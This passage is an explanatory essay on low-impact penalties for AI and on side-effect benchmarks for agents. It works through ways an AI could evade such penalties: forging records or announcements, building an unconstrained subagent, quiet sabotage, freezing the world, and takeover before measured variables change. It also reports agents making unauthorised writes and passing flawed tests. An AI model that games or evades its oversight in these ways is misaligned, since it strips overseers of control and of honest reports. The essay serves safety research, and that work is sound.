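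Armstrong's approach is to confine the permitted impact to one channel. In *Reduced impact AI*, a comet is heading for Earth, and governments have built a giant laser on the moon but lack the data to aim it. An AI has to supply the coordinates. Call its message O. The penalty now compares two worlds that both contain the message:

R = max |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | not-X, O)|.

The second probability requires that the message can appear when the AI is off. Armstrong connects the output wire to a noisy gas, whose random fluctuations could in principle produce any message. If the coordinates have twelve digits, the gas produces the right ones about once in a trillion attempts, which is enough to define the conditional probability. The figures below are invented.

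| Event | Given not-X and O | Given X and O, AI only answers | Given X and O, AI also escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laser destroys the comet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Copies of the AI appear on other computers | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Saving the planet no longer adds to R, because the same coordinates would have saved it if the gas had typed them. Escaping still adds 0.90. Conditioning on O also removes much of the publicity problem, since people who receive perfect coordinates will think the AI worked whether the AI or the gas typed them.

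Daniel Dewey pointed out a flaw in the first version. If correct coordinates arrive although the signal never got through, something other than the gas probably produced them. Suppose a stray cosmic ray has a one-in-a-billion chance of switching the AI on. That is a thousand times more likely than the gas producing the right digits by chance, so the baseline world almost certainly contains a running AI. Armstrong therefore specifies that the gas, and nothing else, produced the message.

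The method does not make the message safe. If the AI sends a recipe for a cancer drug that causes fatal heart disease ten years later, R is still zero, because the same recipe would kill the same people if the gas had typed it. Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel", and the 2013 post acknowledges that the method mainly blocks the AI's other routes of influence. Restricting the output to a few digits helps with a laser, but a drug recipe is too long for that. Armstrong also suggests a reduced penalty for effects that pass through the channel, which would discourage very large ones but bring back some of the pressure to do nothing.

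### Conditioning on a later announcement

Armstrong and Levinstein's next method still includes the message in the comparison. They first put a substitute in the box, such as a chatbot or a person sworn to eternal silence, to answer whenever the AI fails to start. A coherent message is then no longer evidence that the AI ran. But the penalty gives the AI an incentive to imitate the substitute perfectly, so it would give no better advice than a chatbot.

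To get better advice from the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein condition the penalty on evidence of success. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector does so if the AI is off. If the chosen stock has outperformed all the others a year later, the owners announce this (A). Without the AI, the probability of the announcement, P(A | not-X), is 1/1000. The penalty compares the world in which the AI picked the winner with the world in which the random selector did. The AI may raise the chance of a winning pick from 0.001 to 0.6 without any penalty, but everything else should look as it would after a lucky guess. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely a result that could have happened without it.

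They warn that an AI told to bring about A would be dangerous, since it could forge the announcement. Conditioning on A is much safer, provided P(A | not-X) is not too low. Suppose false announcements happen once in a million cases when the AI is off, and genuine wins happen a thousand times as often. Then, given not-X and A, the stock really did win with probability 0.999. If the AI is on and forges the announcement, that probability is 0, and R registers a gap of 0.999 as long as the stock's actual performance is on the list.

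With a harder task, the same method can reward forgery. If the random selector would multiply the owners' fortune by ten only once in ten million cases, false announcements are ten times as common as true ones, so the probability that the fortune is real, given not-X and A, is only about 0.09. An AI that forges the announcement is 0.09 away from this baseline, while one that honestly makes the owners rich is 0.91 away. The method therefore suits results that could plausibly happen by luck, but not most cures for cancer.

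The formula compares only worlds where the announcement is made, so it also fails to limit what the AI does in worlds where its stock loses. A designer would need a second comparison for those worlds.

### Two AIs and an asteroid

In the paper's last main example, a laser needs two coordinates to hit an approaching asteroid. An AI called Alice supplies the x-coordinate, and another called Bob supplies the y-coordinate. The designers make each AI care only about worlds in which the other is off, however confident it is that the other is running. In those worlds, Alice expects the laser to miss whatever she does, so giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact. Bob reasons the same way about y. Both give the correct coordinate, and the laser destroys the asteroid.

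Suppose each coordinate has a thousand possible values and is chosen at random if its AI fails to start. With Bob off, Alice's answer raises the probability of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand, an increase of about 0.001. With both AIs on, a hit is almost certain. But if Alice escaped and started building factories, the change would be large whether or not Bob was running, so R would count it in full.

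The arrangement fails if the AIs can observe each other. A robot that has to act as though its partner is off, while seeing it move, must invent a strange explanation, and Armstrong and Levinstein regard its behaviour as undefined. They considered having each AI learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds where the other is off and then apply it everywhere, but the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits all of those worlds too. People find that concept artificial, but nobody has a reliable rule for excluding such concepts.

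Alice's assumption also leads her to nearly ignore harm that would begin after the impact date. She judges every plan as if the asteroid will hit, which would leave little to harm.

A coordinate may also be an unsafe message. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's 2017 notice of the paper, argued that if the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can ask a system that only solves mathematical problems. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, the "correct" coordinate might be one that influences the world through a mechanism the designers didn't intend. A three-digit number leaves little room for this, but the AI still chooses where a very powerful laser points.

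### Lowering μ

A simpler way to get useful work is to start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designers might lower μ a million times without effect, and that the next reduction might take it past the useful range into the dangerous one.

Whether this happens depends on how wide the useful range of μ is. The range runs from b/(t − r) to a/r, where *a* and *r* are the harmless plan's gain and penalty, *b* is the takeover's extra gain and *t* is the takeover's penalty. The upper limit is therefore a(t − r)/(br) times the lower. The table again uses 0.95 for *a* and 0.04 for *b*, with the designers starting μ at 1,000 and halving it each time.

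| Harmless plan's penalty, r | Takeover's penalty, t | Useful range of μ | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Result of halving μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.09 to 47.5 | about 560 | Harmless plan at 31.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 to 1.06 | 1.06 | Nothing at 1.95, takeover at 0.98 |

The second row might describe a success so newsworthy that it changes nearly as much as a takeover would. The designers would have found the useful range there by reducing μ by 1% at a time. In general, they cannot skip the range if they divide μ at each step by less than the ratio in the fourth column, but to choose such a step they would need to know a lower bound for that ratio in advance. The bound depends on the least conspicuous takeover the AI can devise, which they don't know.

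The operators may also fail to notice that they have left the safe range. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI may foresee long-term effects of a plan that its operators do not, so the plan can look successful to them when they decide to stop lowering μ.

Other designs avoid searching for a fixed μ. Overman and Bayati raise the weight after each observed failure and lower it after safe actions. This holds the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target, but it is little help if the first bad outcome is a takeover. Nayebi ranks caution about irreversible effects strictly above the task, so no gain in u can justify any loss of caution. This works if many useful plans are equally cautious, so that the agent can choose among them by u. If every useful plan has an irreversible effect, the agent does nothing.

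*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents asked one another for favours, some of which were traps that would harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team reduced the harm rate among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about the damage caused by earlier edits seemed to work differently, because agents could keep helping and choose safer ways to do it. Such feedback is only an option when people can survive the earlier mistakes and learn from them.

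### Normal readings and frozen worlds

An AI that has cured cancer could keep the official number of deaths constant by altering the death register, without killing anyone. According to *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an AI could in theory take over the cosmos with little change in GDP, but it would more plausibly change only the GDP measurements that reach it. Forgery helps the AI only if the variable is the registered number of deaths rather than the actual number. When the variables have to be recorded measurements, the best protection is to use many independent ones, such as burials, pension payments and census returns. If the AI had a 99% chance of altering any one record unnoticed, it would have only a 37% chance of altering a hundred independent records unnoticed. But if every record reached the AI's forecasts through the same data feed, the AI would only need to alter that feed.

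Arbital describes several AIs that go further and act to keep the world itself close to how it would otherwise have been. One edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. Another spreads across galaxies to keep all matter as close as possible to its expected state. A third paints the cars with nanomachines that quietly build a weather-control system, so that its later tasks will not disturb the weather.

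How much a penalty encourages this depends on what it compares. As with the prevented hurricanes, a penalty on the expected difference between futures rewards control, while a comparison of probabilities penalizes it, because a world frozen in its most likely state is far more predictable than the world without the AI. Suppose that, without the AI, the noon temperature in a city on a given day next year has an average of 20°C and a standard deviation of 5°C. If the AI holds it at exactly 20°C, the total variation distance between the forecasts with and without the AI, sorted into one-degree ranges, is about 0.92. If the AI leaves the weather alone, the distance is 0.

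This seems to be an advantage of Armstrong's method, but the method protects only existing uncertainty. If the AI can predict that its work will raise the temperature by two degrees, it can reduce R by lowering the temperature again.

### Small impacts that add up

On the figures used earlier, an AI that draws 0.1 megawatts from a county's electricity supply changes the distribution of demand by a total variation distance of about 0.002. A thousand such AIs, each of which calculates that its own impact is low, together draw 100 megawatts and change the distribution by a distance of about 0.99.

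Armstrong and Levinstein list this kind of accumulation as a known issue and propose to handle it with the same indifference that stops AIs from relying on one another as backups. But indifference does not stop the impacts from adding up, because each AI's 0.1 megawatts moves the distribution by 0.002 whether or not it considers the others. The asteroid laser even uses indifference to combine two small measured impacts into a large one.

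A designer could use a single switch event for the whole group, so that the baseline contains none of the AIs. But total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so once the group's distance from the baseline reaches 0.99, another AI can add at most 0.01. Someone with authority over all the AIs would have to set a limit for the group and divide it among them.

### Using great power to restore the baseline

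In the comments on the 2012 post, Yudkowsky objected that these failures share a cause. Keeping billions of variables on their baseline path is an enormous task, and an AI can do it better the more of the world it controls. He thought a huge penalty over the whole world was an obvious recipe for "something that will exert lots and lots of power", and that giving the variables different weights would not help.

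Christiano replied that the AI "can always choose to do nothing", so with u capped at 1 it will reject any plan with an expected μR above 1. The designer therefore needs a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for massive nanotechnology but stays low for some useful plan. If μ is 2 and the takeover's R is 0.9, the takeover scores at most 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is worse than the score of 0 for doing nothing.

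Armstrong added that "we want the initial grab to be penalised, whatever happens after", which is why the measure takes the largest difference at any moment. The 2013 post compares the worlds only at the fifty-year mark, and a reader suggested that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one resetting everything. Armstrong answered that the AI would have to recreate the art and engineering of those years and build people with false memories. It would also have to catch the light that had already left the solar system, perhaps with mirrors, and then hide the mirrors. He proposed recording the data more finely at greater distances from Earth. The reader also suggested a second comparison after sixty years, to catch subtler influences left by the AI. Armstrong answered that the comparison could cover the whole interval between the two dates.

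Both replies assume that doing nothing incurs no penalty. But in wedrifid's story about the halting program, refusing to answer revealed information, and another reader noted that an AI that switches itself off leads its makers to move on to their next project. Armstrong's solution was to define inaction as a blank output, which is also what people see when the chance event erases the AI's answer. People then react the same way in either case, as long as the operators destroy every other trace of the AI's reasoning.

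The replies also depend on the first large step changing some variable, and on the AI foreseeing this. Armstrong acknowledged that his scheme would not protect against some types of "miracle science", meaning technology so far beyond ours that an AI could take control before any variable on the list changed.

The argument also assumes that doing nothing carries no penalty, which is true when the AI makes its first choice but may not be true later. Suppose the AI gives an answer that seems harmless, then learns that it will lead to a new energy technology, with a difference of 0.6 in ten years. If the AI does nothing, R will be 0.6. Discrediting the physicists involved might reduce R to 0.05, even if R is defined as the largest difference at any moment, because the difference of 0.6 has not happened yet. The AI would still reject a takeover with an R of 0.9, so Christiano and Armstrong can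 answer Yudkowsky's most extreme case. Their answer is much weaker against quiet sabotage, which needs little power and lowers the penalty.

### Agents that build other agents

An AI could also leave the forbidden work to a second machine, a *subagent*. Armstrong's 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows why this weakens penalties on an agent's own abilities, such as attainable utility preservation. In the post's example, a robot in a small grid earns its reward by reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on how much faster or slower the robot could reach a red button than it could from its starting position, eight squares away. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a long detour.

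Suppose each step multiplies the value of reaching a button by 0.9 (an invented figure). At the start, the robot is eight steps from the red button, so its ability to reach it is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. One step away, that ability is worth 0.9, so passing that close incurs a penalty of 0.47. The robot can avoid this penalty by assembling a second robot from parts lying nearby and sending it down the short route. Because the first robot has not moved, its own ability is still worth 0.43 and the penalty is zero.

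This works only if the builder gives up control of the second robot. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south!", the builder could have the red button pressed in one move, and the builder's measured ability would rise. The builder therefore programs the second robot to ignore such orders and fixes the program before attaching the legs. Counting the second robot's abilities as the builder's own would require a definition of a subagent, which is hard to give. A boulder rolling past the red button would do the same job, but it makes no decisions, so it makes no sense to ask what would happen if it decided to turn south.

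The second robot is still partly constrained. If it pressed the red button, the penalty would rise, because the builder could have got that result by waiting. In effect, a rule against gaining the ability to change something has weakened into a rule against changing it. The twenty billion questions impose only the weaker rule to begin with, so building a second robot weakens a comparison of world states much less, since steel output changes in the same way whichever machine seizes the steelworks.

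The baseline matters here too. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the builder can finish its subagent and then stay idle for ever. The subagent exists in both branches of every later comparison, so even a penalty on world states is zero from then on, and the subagent's actions go unpenalised unless the penalty counted them when the subagent was built. Under Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the subagent is never built if the signal is blocked, so everything it does counts as a difference between X and not-X.

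## Testing the comparison in simulations and on working agents

In the real world the gas either blocks the signal or lets it through, so nobody can observe both outcomes. In a simulation, a tester can run both and count the differences. A reader of *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested doing this with the squares in Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a living square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are.

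### Counting squares in the Game of Life

Armstrong found it interesting that different boards in the game can turn into the same board, so an AI could do something useful and, a million steps later, leave the board exactly as it would have been without the AI. Another reader added that although the game's rules involve no chance, an AI with limited computing power would still have to forecast the game with probabilities.

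An example with invented figures shows why Armstrong expected chaos to make the count misleading. Suppose 200 squares belong to a constantly changing pattern in which each square is alive 30% of the time. If the agent disturbs the pattern once, the two runs soon become unrelated there, and any given square differs between them with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The count is then about 84, even though the pattern behaves as it did before. If the agent instead permanently destroys a stable 2-by-2 block, the count is 4. Unpredictable hurricanes inflated the result of the feature-distance formula in the same way.

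### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turns the Game of Life into a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent walks around a 26-by-26 grid, adding or removing living cells next to it. It earns points for filling marked squares with living cells or for clearing red cells, and then leaves through an exit. Green patterns often lie in the way but don't affect the agent's points, so they test whether the agent leaves them intact without anyone telling it to. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

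To score a run that lasted *t* steps, the tester takes a copy of the starting board and lets it develop for *t* steps with no agent. Both boards then continue for another 1,000 steps while the program records each state. For every square, the program calculates the fraction of those 1,000 states in which the square holds a green cell, and does the same for other cell types. The side-effect score is the earth mover's distance between the two boards' maps of these fractions, so it reflects how far life has moved as well as how much. Moving one living cell by one square adds about 0.2, moving it by five squares adds about 0.76, and destroying it adds 1.

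The averages remove differences that are only in timing. A "blinker" is a row of three living cells that flips between horizontal and vertical at every step. If an agent delays a blinker by one step, the two boards always differ in four squares, but their averages are identical because on both boards the centre square is always alive and each of the four outer squares is alive half the time.

This follows Armstrong's order of subtraction but averages over time instead of over possible futures. Averaging over time works on these boards because patterns settle down or regrow in far fewer than 1,000 steps. It would not work in a world where one accident can change everything afterwards. The program also averages each square separately, so it can miss changes in how squares vary together, just as separate checks missed the joint control of two newspapers.

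On boards with random elements, noise still makes two runs without any agent differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells. The restless pattern has 60 living cells on average, so it would score about 6 instead of 84. That is still higher than the destroyed block's score of 4, so it helps that SafeLife scores green and yellow cells separately. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded states, so cutting it to a tenth would take 100,000 states.

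Wainwright and Eckersley tested their agents on a fixed set of 100 levels of each type, and the agents played each level ten times. Some agents trained only on points for the task, while others also lost points for every square that differed from its starting condition. The scores below are fractions of the largest possible value, and the noise for yellow cells is about 0.1 on this scale.

| Task | Penalty weight | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
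|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, still board | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| Create patterns, still board | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| Remove patterns, still board | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none present |
| Remove patterns, still board | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | none present |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

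On still boards, the penalty reduced the damage, but the agent did somewhat worse at its task. On boards with spawners, the penalty made the agent much more destructive towards the yellow patterns, because every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting board, so the agent gained by removing it. The agent at the sushi belt interfered for the same reason. In a separate task where the agent only had to reach the exit, a penalty weight of 0.1 reduced the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

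Wainwright and Eckersley use their measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it could learn that only green cells count, without learning to avoid side effects in general.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife to test attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. The agent had only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from what the agent saw during 100,000 steps of random exploration. Nobody told the agent that green patterns mattered. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

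| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because the agent usually earned no reward there under the simple penalty on departures from the starting board. On the three still tasks, the simple penalty prevented side effects about as well as attainable utility preservation or better, but it earned less reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary goal was enough because destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve at once. They also found that the agent stopped moving when they set the penalty's weight too high, as we would expect if μ were too high.

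The agents played the same levels they had trained on, usually in sets of eight, and side effects tended to increase with larger sets. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's step-by-step impact signal to train a separate safety agent, and reported results on levels not used in training. That test is harder, but the tester still knows in advance which patterns on the board count.

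### A procedure for office software

A similar test is possible for agents that work in office software, because a calendar or mailbox is a database that a tester can copy. The procedure has five steps.

1. Copy the starting state, so that both runs begin with identical data.
2. Let one copy run with the agent and the other without it, for the same simulated time and with the same automatic jobs.
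3. Discard timestamps, routine log entries and other fields that vary for no important reason.
4. Subtract one final state from the other, listing every record that is missing, added or different.
5. Separate the changes that the user requested from the rest.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) applies the first two steps to a narrower question, whether an agent's attempt to recover from an error helps or harms. It starts the branches of a run from the same state and applies the recovery operation in only one. The branches share their history, model and settings, so any difference between them comes from the decision to attempt recovery.

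Suppose a user asks an agent to move Friday's budget review from 10:00 to 11:00, when the user has a dentist's appointment. During the test, an automatic job also adds public holidays to the calendar.

| Record | Final state without the agent | Final state with the agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of budget review | 10:00 | 11:00 | Requested |
| Dentist's appointment | Present | Deleted | Unrequested |
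| Public holiday on Monday | Added | Added | No difference |
| Budget review last modified | 1 March | 4 March | Discarded |
| Access log | 3 lines | 9 lines | Discarded |
| Emails to attendees | 0 | 4 | Depends on the request |

The agent made room for the meeting by deleting the appointment. It would still pass a test that checked only the new start time. Comparing the calendar before and after the run would catch the deletion, but would also count the public holiday as an effect of the agent. Subtraction alone cannot complete the fifth step, as the four emails show, because the databases do not record whether the user wanted the attendees to know.

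A single pair of runs is often not enough, because a language model's words and actions are partly random. If the agent deletes the appointment in 3% of runs, there is a 54% chance that 20 runs will include no deletion. The tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs.

### Discarding too much and too little

The third step coarse-grains the final states, since states that differ only in discarded fields count as the same. If the tester discards every field that contains a time, this removes the last-modified dates but also the start of every meeting, so an agent that moved the wrong meeting would appear to have changed nothing. If the tester discards the outbox as a routine log, the test will miss an invitation that the agent sent to 200 customers.

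Discarding too little detail causes false alarms. If the comparison includes the last-modified date, even a perfect run differs from the baseline in an unrequested way, which is the same problem as when comparing complete worlds. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, reports a similar problem in WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in business software. The software gave each hardware record a new serial number, so 27 planned pairs of runs failed a check that their set-ups matched. A tester can find many such fields by running the same correct script twice and seeing what differs.

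*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) automated most of the procedure for 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each run starts from an identical database, and a program compares the tables before and after. The task's author lists the expected changes and the fields to ignore, such as when a record was last updated. Any other change fails the task, even if the agent did everything else correctly. Using the starting state as the baseline is harmless here because only the agent acts in the sandbox. If a holiday import were also running, the tester would need the second copy.

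The nine models that Pysklo and colleagues tested passed between 29% and 76% of tasks. Agents could fail a task by leaving work unfinished or by making unrequested changes, so these pass rates do not measure how often the agents did damage.

### Gaps in AppWorld and WorkArena

AppWorld, a benchmark from 2024, runs agents in nine simulated everyday apps. Its tests check for the requested result and for unintended changes in the final database, as Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) describe in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. Abrich checked how well this works by taking correct runs, adding a mistake to each, and submitting them to the benchmark's tests.

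One task is to request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last request, which created a fourth request and an extra notification, and the run still passed. The tests check which tables changed and whether the old requests are intact, and they use the recipient to match each new request to an expected payment. They do not count the new requests, so worlds where a coworker receives one request and worlds where the coworker receives two fall in the same cell.

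Abrich examined 16 task templates and found that duplicates passed the tests in all six tasks from two of them. Adding one count to the tests for each of these two templates caught the duplicates in all six tasks and still passed the correct runs. Three published training methods take their rewards from these tests and use a set of tasks that includes the dinner task, so an agent that sent the duplicate would earn full reward in training.

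In WorkArena, a script in the web page sets a flag when an agent changes a field outside its task, but submitting the form loads a new page and usually erases the flag. When Abrich ran the test once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an agent's script had filled in an extra field. In a follow-up experiment, a version that stored the flag elsewhere caught every extra field.

Abrich designed the mistakes after reading the tests, so the audit proves that the tests have gaps but not how often agents make mistakes that the tests miss. In 29 of AppWorld's published runs, the agent repeated a payment request without anyone planting the error. All 29 had already failed, some because their tests did count requests.

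### Checking permission for each write

SABench, which *Task Success Is Not Enough* introduced in October 2026, checks an agent's actions against what the user authorised instead of comparing two worlds. Each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks comes with a list of authorised writes, where a write is any action that changes stored data or sends something. A program extracts each successful write from the record of the agent's actions and flags any that are not on the list, except marking an email as read while handling it. A separate check replays the writes to determine whether the agent met the goal.

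In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's complaint, and another system has an open ticket about the same complaint. Four of the 11 models replied as asked and then commented on the ticket. The benchmark counts the comment as unauthorised.

Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Unauthorised writes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models met the goal about equally often.

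The 12.8% needs careful interpretation because the program counts the goal as met in 45 of the tasks whatever the agent does. The requests in these tasks are ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description of the one to forward. The agent should ask a question before writing anything, and there is no goal to check.

| Tasks | Runs | With unauthorised writes | Share among runs that met the goal |
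|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request | 1,716 | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| Ambiguous request | 495 | 38.8% | 38.8%, goal met automatically |
| All | 2,211 | 15.2% | 12.8% |

Most of the 12.8% therefore comes from agents that guessed when they should have asked. When the request was clear, about one successful run in 25 included something extra.

The researchers checked writes because a test of the final state can pass an agent that guessed which email to forward. The forwarded email exists, as requested, and nothing in the mailbox shows that the user might have meant the other one. This objection is strongest against tests that look only for the requested result, since a full comparison of states would also list the extra ticket comment. A full comparison could still miss a change that the agent made and then undid, such as cancelling a series of meetings and restoring it, if the intermediate step left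 no record. A permission check, by contrast, covers only the agent's own writes, so it misses what other programs or people do in response to a permitted write.

The permission list also depends on someone's judgement. Three people who did not know the benchmark's verdicts reviewed 106 writes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In one calendar task, for instance, the agent may move a meeting but may not send new invitations to outside partners, though some users would expect it to. If only writes visible to outsiders count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

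Telling agents to ask before risky writes reduced violations but also made the agents less useful. On a harder subset of 115 tasks, GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorised writes fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, and the share of goals it met fell from 95.7% to 79.1%.

### Other recent benchmarks

*ComplexMCP* (2026) represents the software's state as a nested list of settings and values, and counts the elements that changed but should not have. This count gives a changed display setting the same weight as a deleted contact. Kovalenko and Redchych instead label each tool by its consequences. They class moving a calendar event as an ordinary write because the user can move it back. Sending an email adds only one message to the mailbox, but they label it "destructive" because the recipients have read it.

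*ClashBench* (2026) tests whether an agent completed its task by interfering with other useful work on the same machine. This is closer to the worry about an AI that seizes resources, because the interference harms something outside the task.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can list every unrequested side effect in advance, and recommends a dedicated review of the whole run to find them. AI reviewers are not yet reliable at this. In a test cited by Abrich, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs with bad side effects.

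### Systems that nobody can reset

All these tests need a world that the tester can copy, and the copy contains only the consequences that its builders included. Pysklo and colleagues left out notifications and other internal effects that the agent cannot see. If the agent cancels a meeting in their copy of a calendar, no attendee gets the news and cancels a flight in response. Zhang (2026) notes in *Seen Is Set in Stone* that recent side-effect tests concentrate on writes, although reading can also have consequences, such as when opening a message sends its author a read receipt.

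*Planarian* (2026) describes a system for saving, branching and undoing the state of an agent's environment, and points out that this has to cover remote services as well as the local machine. A tester usually cannot return a remote service to an earlier state, and cannot make its users forget an email they have read. *ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on live websites by blocking the final request that would place an order or submit a form. Blocking the request prevents the main irreversible effect, but the tester then never observes that effect, and the browsing beforehand may still change something.

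Once an agent has acted on a live system, the operator has no matching run without it. The operator can compare the system before and after, but other users will have made some of the changes. Armstrong and Levinstein's switch event suggests a partial remedy. An operator could give the agent to a randomly chosen half of 2,000 similar accounts and compare the two halves. This would estimate the agent's average effect, but a small number of serious mistakes could go unnoticed. If appointments normally go missing in 10 of every 1,000 accounts, chance alone will often make the halves differ by four or more accounts, so three that the agent damaged would not stand out. The comparison would also miss any change that affected both halves equally, such as damage to a server they share.
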